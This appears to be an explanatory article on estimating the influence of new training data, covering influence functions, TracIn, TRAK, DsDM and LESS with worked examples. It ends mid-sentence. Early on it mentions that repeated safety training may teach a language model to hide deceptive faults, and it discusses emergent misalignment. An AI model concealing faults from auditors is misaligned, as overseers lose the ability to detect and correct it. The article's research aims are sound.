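# Choosing New Training Data with Influence Estimates and Predicting What a Model Will Learn from It

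## What does it mean to know the effect of new training data in advance?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a body of example text well, so the choice of text determines much of what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers can read the text before training begins, but they usually cannot tell what kind of model it will produce.

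A developer who maintains a customer-service assistant has collected 10,000 new dialogues and must decide whether to add them to the training data. Each dialogue is a training example, one item for the model to learn from. The training procedure scores the model on an example with a loss, a number that is lower when the model gave the text a higher probability. It then computes the gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, on one small batch of examples after another. The developer can also use the loss to test the model. If they set aside fifty refund requests with good answers and never train on them, the model's loss on those fifty measures how well it handles refunds. A small set like this, which represents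 the behaviour the developer cares about, is called a target set.

Models are normally trained in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict a huge amount of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as prompts paired with the responses the model should give. The 10,000 dialogues would probably be used in fine-tuning, where they could make up a large share of the data.

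The naive way to learn the effect of new data, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), is to change the dataset, retrain the model and look at the result. This requires a full training run for every question, and a developer with twenty candidate collections has more than a million possible combinations to test. Knowing the effect earlier also matters for safety. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now catch failures such as deception only by auditing a finished model. They must then apply more safety training or trace the fault to its source and filter the data, and both are slow and expensive. Repeated safety training can also overfit to the tests that exposed the fault, and may teach the model to hide it. Reading the data beforehand often doesn't reveal its effect, because training on a narrow flaw sometimes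 produces broad bad behaviour, which is known as emergent misalignment.

Three research tasks are relevant to the developer's decision. Training data attribution deals with data that a model has already used. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as measuring how much each part of the training data, usually a single example, influenced the model's behaviour. If the assistant has started to promise refunds it cannot give, the developer can use attribution to look for the old dialogues that taught it to. Data selection means choosing which examples to train on from a candidate pool, the collection of examples on offer. Perhaps only 2,000 of the 10,000 are worth having. Behaviour prediction means predicting what a whole dataset will teach the model. In the version that Chen and colleagues propose, a forecaster receives a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a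 type of failure, and returns the probability that fine-tuning will meaningfully increase that failure. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) has a similar aim for preference datasets, which record which of two responses is better.

All three tasks estimate the result of a training run that has not taken place. This is true even of attribution, where the data is already in the model. Holding an old dialogue responsible for a behaviour means claiming that the model would have behaved differently without it, and nobody trained the model without it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives this common problem a simple notation. Each available example has a weight, where 0 means that training leaves the example out and 1 means that it counts normally. The list of all the weights is w, and f(w) is the measurement of interest, such as the loss on the refund requests, after training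 with those weights. Computing f(w) exactly requires the training run, so the task is to find a function f̂ that takes little compute and gives f̂(w) ≈ f(w). *GRASP* (2026) poses the selection problem in much the same way, as ranking candidate subsets of a pretraining corpus by the target loss that each would give after retraining.

Chance limits how accurate any such estimate can be. Training usually starts from random parameters or takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split an estimate's expected squared error into two parts: its squared distance from the average outcome, which a better attribution method can reduce, and the variance of outcomes around that average, which does not depend on the method. They remove the variance by fixing the random choices, then estimate how one specific model would have turned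 out if trained on other data. For a future run, the average is usually more useful, because the developer wants dialogues that help regardless of those random choices.

### Four changes to the data

"The effect of an example" can refer to several changes. In the table, z is an example already in the training data and z′ is a new one.

| Change | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an example | What if the model had never trained on z? | f(w with z at weight 0) − f(w) |
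| Reweighting an example | How fast does the result change as z counts slightly more? | the slope of f as the weight of z changes |
| Adding a new example | What if the model also trained on z′? | f(w with z′ at weight 1) − f(w) |
| Replacing a mixture | What if training drew on its sources in other proportions, w′? | f(w′) − f(w) |

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, separate removal, reweighting and mixture replacement in this way and warn that an estimate for one does not justify an estimate for another. Reweighting often takes the least compute to estimate, so many methods compute the slope and then treat removal as a step along it. Deng and colleagues show the standard form, in which removing one example from a training objective that averages over n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n. The result is accurate only if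 f is nearly linear between the example's current weight and zero.

A toy example shows how the effect of a small change in weight can mispredict the effect of deleting data. Suppose that training consists of averaging four numbers, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and that the target is 2. The average is 2.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Giving the 10 slightly less weight moves the average towards 2 and reduces the error, so the 10 looks harmful if we judge it by the slope of the error with respect to its weight. But deleting the 10 moves the average to 0 and raises the error to 4. Adding a 1 to the original four numbers would have moved the average to 2.2 and cut the error to 0.04, but a list of scores for those four numbers would not include the 1.

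Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found similar disagreements in a small but real image classifier. They chose a model simple enough to have a single best set of parameters, so that they could compute the effects accurately instead of relying on rough estimates. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing them still gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of reweighting them. So when two methods disagree about which examples matter, both may be accurate but estimating different effects.

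The effect also depends on how the model is trained on the new data. Li and colleagues ranked examples by the effect of taking one gradient step on each, and again by the effect of slightly raising each example's weight and letting the model settle at its new optimum. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Our developer could use the dialogues in a short extra round of training on the present assistant or in a complete retraining. Influence functions, the best-known formulas for the effect of a small change in weight, fit the extra round better. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes them as closer to fine-tuning near the final parameters than to retraining from scratch, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found them a poor match for retraining in neural networks.

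### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers who report success on "unseen" data can mean three things that differ greatly in difficulty.

The easiest case to predict is a new combination of known examples. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures, and recorded the margin by which each classifier favoured the correct label for a given test picture. It then fitted a linear function that predicts this margin from a list of 50,000 ones and zeros marking which pictures were present. For new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and true average margins exceeded 0.99. However, the function ignores what the pictures show, so it cannot predict the effect of adding a picture from outside the original 50,000. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the same limit in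 its simulator of training runs, which learns two numbers for each training example and cannot handle a run that includes an example absent from past runs.

The effect of new examples of a familiar kind is harder to know in advance. The 10,000 dialogues would be such examples if they came from the same customers and help desk as the old ones. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) addresses this case. An earlier measure, the data Shapley value, averages an example's contribution across many subsets of one fixed dataset, so adding one example in principle means recalculating the value of every example. The paper instead defines an example's value as its expected contribution when the rest of the dataset is drawn at random from the data's source. This value is meaningful even for an example that no model has trained on, provided that the source stays the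 same.

Effects are hardest to predict for a new kind of data, such as dialogues in another language or dialogues written by another AI model. Past training runs contain nothing closely comparable, so a forecaster has to rely on a general rule about how text changes models, without evidence that the rule holds for the new data.

*On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests one simulator under conditions close to all three. The simulator reads the text of each example through a separate language encoder, so it can make a prediction for new examples, though not necessarily an accurate one. The table gives results from small models on RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and WebNLG (turning structured facts into prose). The error is the mean squared error of the predicted test loss over the whole run. The rank correlation measures how well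 the simulator ordered the test examples by their final loss, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no correlation with the true order.

| Training data in the simulated run | RTE: error | RTE: rank correlation | WebNLG: error | WebNLG: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning on one task* | | | | |
| Known examples, new run | 0.036 | 0.746 | 0.011 | 0.985 |
| Unseen examples | 0.346 | 0.913 | 1.251 | 0.892 |
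| *Tuning on several tasks with instructions* | | | | |
| Known examples, new run | 0.220 | 0.644 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
| Training set from outside the familiar distribution | 0.781 | −0.082 | 2.398 | 0.358 |

With unseen examples, the error rose about tenfold on RTE and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG, although the order of the test examples stayed largely right. With training sets from outside the familiar distribution, the order broke down as well. Chai and colleagues describe the simulator's generalisation to unseen training data as robust, but their figures support this only for ranking test examples within a familiar task, not for predicting the size of an effect or for a new kind of data. Even the ranking is made easier because the simulator starts from the true loss at the first step, and a test example that is hard at the start may well be hard at the end.

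The model can be new as well as the data, and Chen and colleagues built their benchmark to test both together. They reserved the five most capable of 17 models for testing, along with a separate group of datasets, so a forecaster fitted to the behaviour of weaker models has to predict what unfamiliar data will do to stronger ones. This is much closer to a developer's real situation than predicting the effect of a new random half of an old dataset. The correlation of 0.99 in the datamodel experiment is impressive, but it doesn't show that the function can predict the effect of 10,000 dialogues for which it has no entries.

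### Value depends on the model and the moment

Even a correct answer about the dialogues holds only for a particular model at a particular point in its training. Matlin and colleagues capture this with a quantity they call conditional data value:

Δf(a | θₜ, w, Bₜ)

Here a is the data change under consideration, such as adding the dialogues. θₜ is the model's parameters at checkpoint t, a copy of the model saved during training. w is the mixture of training data, and Bₜ is the amount of training that remains. We train the saved model until the budget runs out, once with the change and once without, and measure f after each run. The value of the change is the difference between the two measurements.

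Each condition can alter the answer. If the assistant already handles refunds well, another 10,000 refund dialogues may add almost nothing, even though older refund dialogues taught it the skill and would score highly in any attribution. Dialogues about disputed invoices may teach it little until it can add up an invoice, and a good deal after that. The rest of the data matters because, as Ghorbani, Kim and Zou note, the value of a single example typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. The remaining budget matters because later training can build on or erase the effect of dialogues added early, but there is no time for this with dialogues added at the very end.

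Matlin and colleagues conclude that the most influential past examples should not automatically receive the most weight in future training. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but this conclusion needs little more support than the case where a model has already learned what an influential example teaches. Any score for past data depends on the model, data mixture and remaining training budget of the run that produced it, so a developer who applies that score to the next run is assuming that differences between the runs do not matter.

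## How can influence be estimated for an example the model has not trained on?

The best-known way to score new data without training on it began in robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd measurements can distort an estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Frank Hampel (1974) treated an estimate as a function of the data's distribution and took its first derivative. This derivative, the influence curve, gives the rate at which the estimate changes as a tiny share of observations at any value x enters the data, even if nobody has observed that value. For the mean, the rate is x minus the mean, so a single extreme enough outlier can move the mean any distance. For the median, the rate has an upper limit, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

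Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea to machine learning. They replaced the mean with the model's parameters and estimated the effect on the loss on a test example. They mainly studied how a model would change if one of its training examples were removed, but the same derivation covers adding an example.

### Deriving the formula

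Let R(θ) be the average loss on the n training examples when the parameters are θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize R. L(z, θ) is the loss on a candidate z, and ∇ stands for a gradient.

1. At the minimum the training loss has no slope, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Add the candidate with a small weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves by some amount Δ. The slope is zero there too: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
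3. If Δ is small, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. The candidate's own gradient barely changes over such a short distance, so ∇L(z, θ̂) can stand in for it.
4. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The target loss changes by its own gradient times the shift:

change in target loss ≈ −ε ∇L(target, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Adding one ordinary example means setting ε to 1/n. A negative result means that the target loss falls.

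The Hessian measures curvature, which is how the gradient changes as each parameter moves. In a direction of high curvature, even a small move quickly raises the loss on the existing data. Multiplying the candidate's gradient by the inverse Hessian divides it by the curvature. If one parameter has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, and the two don't interact, the same gradient moves the second parameter a hundred times as far.

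Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters in a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of the same digit as the test image looked helpful, though many were harmful, and every image of the other digit looked harmful.

The only information the formula needs about the candidate z is the gradient of its loss at the current parameters, and the formula works the same way whether or not z was in the training set. Our developer can therefore run a new dialogue through the assistant, compute this gradient and obtain a score. Inverting the Hessian directly is infeasible for a large model, so Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹∇L(target, θ̂) once, without writing out the Hessian, and reuse the result for every candidate. Scoring each dialogue then takes one gradient and one dot product.

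*ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to pools of fine-tuning data for language models without computing even the candidate's gradient. It shifts the parameters slightly along the direction calculated from the target and measures how the candidate's loss changes. A candidate scores well if the parameter change that would help the target also lowers the candidate's own loss.

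### Adding one point to a very small model

Suppose a model consists of one number, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 3. The loss on each value is half the squared error, so the best fit is the mean, θ̂ = 2. The target value is 4, so the target loss is ½(2 − 4)² = 2. We want to estimate how adding a 6 to the data would change the target loss.

The gradient of this loss is θ minus the value, so it is −4 for the candidate and −2 for the target. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so H = 1, and with three training examples ε = 1/3. The formula predicts a shift of −(1/3) × (−4) = 1.33 and a change in target loss of −(1/3) × (−2) × (−4) = −2.67. We can check this by refitting to 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose mean is 3. The table also shows a more extreme candidate, 20.

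| | Candidate 6: formula | Candidate 6: refitting | Candidate 20: formula | Candidate 20: refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in θ | 1.33 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Change in target loss | −2.67 | −1.5 | −12 | +1.125 |

For the 6, the formula correctly predicts that the target loss will fall, but it overestimates the fall. The predicted fall is larger than the entire target loss of 2, which is impossible. Two approximations cause the error. Step 3 ignores the curvature that the 6 adds to the training loss. The appendix to Koh and Liang's paper includes an intermediate version that keeps this term and gives a shift of exactly 1. The formula also treats the target loss as a straight line, although the loss curve flattens as θ approaches 4. Even with the correct shift of 1, a straight line would predict a fall of 2 instead of 1.5.

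The formula rates the 20 as more than four times as useful as the 6, but refitting with the 20 carries the model past the target and raises the loss. A developer who chose the candidate with the best score would therefore have made the model worse.

Both errors shrink when the candidate is a small part of the data. If the training set is a hundred copies each of 1, 2 and 3, the predicted fall from adding one 6 is 0.0267 and the true fall is 0.0265. The formula still gives a second 6 the same value as the first, so being accurate for one added example does not make it accurate for large additions.

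### TracIn: following the training steps

The influence function compares where the model settles with and without the candidate. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead follow the updates that training makes. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single step. If training takes a step of size η on example z, the parameters change by −η∇L(z, θ), and so

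change in target loss ≈ −η ∇L(target, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

This formula has no Hessian because the update rule gives the shift directly, so there is no need to work out where the model would settle once the other examples had their effect. In the small model, a step of size 0.1 on the 6 moves θ from 2 to 2.4. The predicted fall in target loss is 0.8, and the true fall is 0.72.

For an example in the training set, TracIn adds up these changes over every step that used the example, counting a fall in loss as positive. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the practical version adds the gradient products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may reduce accuracy. For an example outside the training set, the sum estimates how much the target loss would have fallen if the model had trained on the example at each checkpoint. Garima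 and colleagues consider this use valid as long as we remember that the example did not help produce the checkpoints. For a developer who plans to add dialogues now, the present checkpoint matters most.

The final checkpoint can give poor scores for past data. Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because gradients become small as the loss levels off. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers often use only the last checkpoint anyway, to save computation. It also cites earlier work showing that outliers with very large gradients receive inflated scores, a problem that also affects the 20 in the small model.

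TracIn accurately predicts the effect of a single training step. In a small digit classifier, its predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. To test the complete scores, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, which took too much computation to apply beyond the network's last layer. However, success at finding odd examples in old data doesn't show that a method can predict which new examples will help.

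### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation of the influence function depends on three assumptions:

- **Training has converged.** Step 1 requires a slope of zero.
- **The change is small.** Steps 3 and 5 replace curves with straight lines.
- **The loss is well behaved.** It must be smooth and strictly convex, like a single bowl, so that it has one minimum and an invertible Hessian.

Neural networks usually violate the first and third. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss has many low points and is flat or curves downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang handle those directions by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the small model, damping of 1 would halve the predicted shift to 0.67, so the size of an estimate depends partly on a number the researcher chooses. He and colleagues start from a pretrained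 language model and skip the extra training that would bring it closer to a minimum on their reference data. They therefore call their score a local proxy for influence rather than influence in the classical sense.

Early results were encouraging. Koh and Liang removed training images one at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss for a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. The correlation was 0.86 for the 100 images with the highest scores. In an experiment closer to adding new data, they used influence estimates to alter a single training image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the retrained model would misclassify a chosen test image. This worked for 335 of 591 test images. However, they trained only the top layer of the network, which makes the loss convex, as the formula requires.

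Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They removed high-scoring training examples, continued training from the existing parameters and compared the results with the estimates. In a very small network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For the hardest test image in a set of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

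The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the retraining was an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of one photograph among 1.2 million.

### What the formula does estimate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* replied that the formula gives a good answer to a different question. It divides the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three of them come from asking a different question:

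- The formula starts from the current model, whereas retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their present values.
- The formula leaves out the effect of training an unfinished model for longer.

The other two are approximation errors, one from treating a curved function as linear and one from estimating the inverse Hessian. They were much smaller than the rest in most of the networks tested.

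The paper then defines the proximal Bregman response function, which the formula approximates. To compute it, we start from the current model and change the weight of one example, while penalising changes to the model's predictions on the training data and to its parameters. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three measures of the effect of removing an example. Each row is a different network trained on handwritten digits, and the experiments removed 20 random examples, one at a time.

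| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the current model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is strong evidence that the formula is mathematically sound, although the rank correlations, which matter more for choosing data, were lower in some networks (0.52 for LeNet). It is less helpful to our developer, because the formula estimates what the assistant would be like if it learned one dialogue and otherwise stayed almost the same, and a real round of fine-tuning changes other things too. The middle column is closer to real fine-tuning, and the agreement there is weak, partly because further training changes the model whichever example is missing. Most of that change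 would be the same for two candidate dialogues, so their scores might still show which is better, but they could not predict the assistant's loss after the round.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also defends influence functions, but on different grounds. Because training is partly random, retraining a model once reveals little about the tiny effect of removing one example from a large dataset. A low correlation may therefore reflect noise in the test rather than a fault in the estimate. The paper also proves that the formula does not need a loss shaped like a single bowl. Differentiating through every step of a training run gives another estimate of an example's effect. As training continues with ever smaller steps and the model settles into a local minimum, this estimate approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions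 where the loss is flat. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

The proof makes convexity much less important but still requires training to run for long enough. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also warns that influence functions may struggle with models that have not converged. This applies to a language model at the start of fine-tuning, which has not converged on the new data. The paper notes that differentiating through the training run avoids the problem. Doing so normally takes a lot of computation, but *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) approximates it from a few checkpoints.

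### Candidates without labels

All these methods need a candidate that includes both an input and a reply. Suppose the developer has 10,000 customer questions without replies and can pay staff to answer only 500. Choosing which inputs to label is called active learning. In fine-tuning, the loss measures how well the model predicts the reply, so a question without a reply has no gradient, and the developer has to guess what the gradient would be.

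A guess can mislead, even in the small model. If the new number is equally likely to be 6 or −2, its gradient is either −4 or 4, so the expected score is zero, although either number would move the model by 1. Using the model's own predictions as labels has the same problem. With the loss that language models normally use, the expected gradient is exactly zero if we weight every possible reply by the probability that the model gives it. If the current assistant drafted the replies, the scores would average zero even for questions worth answering, so a useful guess has to contain information that the model lacks.

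In *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026) average the score over a candidate's possible labels, weighted by each label's probability. They estimate these probabilities with a group of models built by resampling the data. In image and text classification, their method needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy than methods that choose the inputs the model is least certain about. However, classification has a short list of possible labels, while a customer question has an enormous number of possible replies.

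In *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, Gupta and Lopez (2026) consider guessed labels impractical even when the label is a number on a continuous scale. Their method, FractAL, needs no guessed labels because it computes influence only for examples that already have labels. It runs several selection strategies side by side and gives a larger share of the next batch to those whose past choices reduced the validation loss. On CIFAR-10 it reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for random selection and 71.2% for the best single strategy, which nobody could have identified in advance. FractAL works only if strategies that found useful examples in earlier rounds continue to do so.

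## How are influence estimates turned into a choice of data?

Once every dialogue has a score, our developer can sort the list and train on the best 2,000. Most selection methods end with this step. But sorting finds the best set only if each example has the same effect whatever else is in the training data, so that the effect of a set is the sum of its members' effects. The methods below all make this assumption and differ in how they obtain the scores.

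### Choosing a subset with a datamodel

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, start from the whole set instead of single examples. Suppose that the developer can afford to train on k examples from the pool. The best choice is the subset that gives the lowest target loss after training:

S* = argmin L(S), over all subsets S of the pool with k examples

L(S) averages over the target examples and the random choices in training. The developer can measure it for any one subset by training a model, but the number of ways to choose 2,000 dialogues from 10,000 has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody can try them all.

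The method, DsDM, therefore replaces L with a datamodel, the kind of linear function that predicted image classifiers' outputs from a list of the pictures in their training sets. For one target example x, the prediction is

L(S) on x ≈ sum of θₓ,ᵢ over the examples i in S

where θₓ,ᵢ is a fixed weight for pool example i. A negative weight means that including the example lowers the loss on x. The developer cares about all fifty refund requests, so DsDM averages each dialogue's weights over the fifty. A dialogue with a weight of −0.3 for one request and 0.1 for another has an average of −0.1 over those two. The predicted target loss of a subset is the sum of its members' averages, and the subset with the lowest sum consists of the k examples with the lowest averages. The developer no longer has to search through subsets.

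Ilyas and colleagues estimated the weights with lasso regression, which sets many of them to zero, because they expected a prediction about one picture to depend on only some of the training pictures. Each of their 300,000 training runs took about 17 seconds on one GPU, and they used the same runs for every test picture. A language model takes far too long to train that many times, so DsDM estimates the weights with a method that needs less compute.

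### TRAK: estimating the weights from gradients

The cheaper estimate comes from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. They start with logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input feature by a parameter, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians have long had a good approximation for the effect of one training example on this total. For a target with features x and a training example with features xᵢ, it is, up to a sign that depends on the label,

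effect ≈ xᵀA⁻¹xᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here A is the curvature of the training loss, so xᵀA⁻¹xᵢ measures the similarity between the two examples after adjusting for curvature. The classifier gives probability pᵢ to the training example's correct label. If it is already certain of the label, 1 − pᵢ is close to zero and the example has little effect. The term hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ accounts for the curvature the example itself contributes. The usual influence function leaves this out, which is why it predicted too large a shift when we added a 6 to the small model's training data.

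TRAK extends the formula to neural networks in three steps:

1. Close to its trained parameters, a network's output changes almost linearly as the parameters change. The gradient of the output on an example can therefore take the place of the features x.
2. This gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. Multiplying it by a random matrix gives a much shorter vector and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
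3. Two networks trained on the same data can differ, so TRAK averages its estimates over a handful of trained models.

TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels on a collection of small photographs and on a language task, and it ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. It was also much more accurate than TracIn and the influence function estimates that Park and colleagues tested.

They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, which they introduced in the same paper. To compute it, we draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and train a model on each. For each test example, we record every model's output. We also predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the training examples in that model's subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs, averaged over many test examples. A few hundred trained models are enough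 to estimate it.

Testing influence estimates on random subsets of the training data was a clear improvement on judging whether the highest-scoring examples seem related to the target. But every subset comes from the same fixed training set, so the score only measures how well the estimates predict the effects of new combinations of known examples. The random subsets also resemble each other, whereas a developer who takes the best 5% of a pool creates a very unusual subset.

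Some evidence suggests that datamodels also work for deliberate changes, at least small ones to a known dataset. Ilyas and colleagues used the datamodels' weights to choose which training pictures to remove. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training pictures was enough to make the retrained classifier misclassify that picture.

A fitted datamodel has one weight for each example in its pool and none for anything else, so a developer who gets new dialogues after fitting it would have to add them to the pool and train more models. TRAK is more flexible in principle because the developer can compute a gradient for any dialogue. But a high linear datamodeling score on the old data would not show that the weights for the new dialogues were accurate.

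### What DsDM achieved

Engstrom and colleagues applied DsDM to C4, a cleaned collection of text from the public web. They cut its English part into 216,948,746 segments of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and chose data for four target tasks:

- **LAMBADA:** supplying the last word of a passage.
- **SQuAD:** answering questions about a Wikipedia extract.
- **Jeopardy:** answering trivia questions.
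- **CS-Algorithms:** solving simple problems such as checking whether brackets balance.

For each task, the DsDM experiments trained language models with 125 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of selected text, then tested them on separate examples of the task. DsDM gave the best results on all four tasks. Its models also matched a larger model trained on random text with ten times the computation. Selecting a smaller share of C4 improved the results, even though the models then trained on the same text more times. This suggests that the order of the ranking was informative, at least near the top.

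The comparison methods chose text that resembled the target. One used a classifier trained to distinguish target examples from ordinary web text, and the other, DSIR, matched the frequencies of short word sequences. Neither consistently beat random selection, and they equalled DsDM only on LAMBADA.

The selected texts help explain why. For SQuAD, the similarity methods chose encyclopedic prose about subjects like the Greek Bible and medieval churches. DsDM chose pages such as an advertisement for leather sofas with a question for the reader, and a dictionary entry that breaks down into repeated nonsense. These look like worse text, but they contain something closer to questions and answers. Text in question-and-answer form was also common among the segments that DsDM ranked lowest. A person filtering by appearance would probably have kept those segments, but training on them was worse than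 training on random text.

Developers of a general model don't know in advance every task it will be used for. Engstrom and colleagues therefore selected data for LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy together and tested the resulting models on 15 other benchmarks. They computed the weights with four models of 125 million parameters and used the selected data to train models of up to 1.3 billion. This assumes that data chosen using small models is also good for training larger ones. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

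| Benchmark | Random text, 1.3B model | DsDM, 1.3B model | Random text, 1.8B model with twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 9.5 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 18.8 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 3.7 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 44.9 | 42.3 | 50.1 |

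The model trained on data selected by DsDM matched the average accuracy of a model trained with twice the computation. Most of the gain came from reading comprehension and factual knowledge, which two of the three target tasks also require, while accuracy on HellaSwag fell. Selecting for LAMBADA alone made accuracy on factual knowledge lower than random selection did. The choice of target tasks therefore matters a lot, even when the developer wants a general improvement. The selection method also mattered, since similarity methods given the same three targets did no better than random selection.

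The most compute-intensive step is calculating a gradient for every segment on each of the four small models. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this step is worthwhile for a large model, whose gradients take tens to thousands of times as much computation. They can also store the results and reuse them for a new target.

### LESS: matching gradients for fine-tuning

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) addressed a problem much closer to our developer's. They had about 270,000 instructions with answers from several public datasets, and a handful of examples of the skill they wanted a model to learn. They looked for the 5% of the pool that would teach this skill best.

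LESS builds on TracIn, which scores a candidate by multiplying its gradient by the gradient of the target. This score depends on the model's checkpoints during fine-tuning, but those checkpoints depend on which data the developer selects. LESS avoids this circularity with a short warm-up, in which it fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saves a checkpoint after each pass. It then scores all the candidates at these four checkpoints.

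Three further changes adapt TracIn to language models.

**Smaller gradients.** Each gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters contains 7 billion numbers. LESS uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The gradient then covers only these matrices, which have less than 2% as many parameters as the original model. A random projection, similar to the one in TRAK, shortens the gradient further to 8,192 numbers.

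**A correction for Adam.** TracIn assumes that each training step moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares. When the model trains on candidate z, Adam updates both averages with the new gradient and moves the parameters in the direction

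Γ(z) = m / √(v + a small constant)

A parameter that normally has large gradients therefore moves less for the same new gradient. LESS uses Γ(z) for the candidate and the ordinary gradient for the target, because only the candidate's gradient updates the parameters. The warm-up supplies the values of m and v.

**Cosine similarity.** An answer's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and this average tends to be smaller for long answers. A dot product therefore favours short ones. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), a short answer's gradient is (6, 0) and a long answer's is (1, 1). The dot products are 6 and 2, so the short answer scores higher even though the long answer's gradient points in the same direction as the target. Cosine similarity ignores the gradients' magnitudes, so it scores the short answer 0.71 and the long answer 1.

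The complete score adds up the similarities over the four checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate η at that stage:

score(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(target, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

If the target has several parts, such as questions in different languages, LESS scores each example against each part and keeps the highest score. An example can therefore be selected even if it helps with only one language.

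Xia and colleagues tested LESS on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDi QA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning problems). Each cell gives three scores, for models trained on a random 5% of the pool, the 5% chosen by LESS, and the whole pool.

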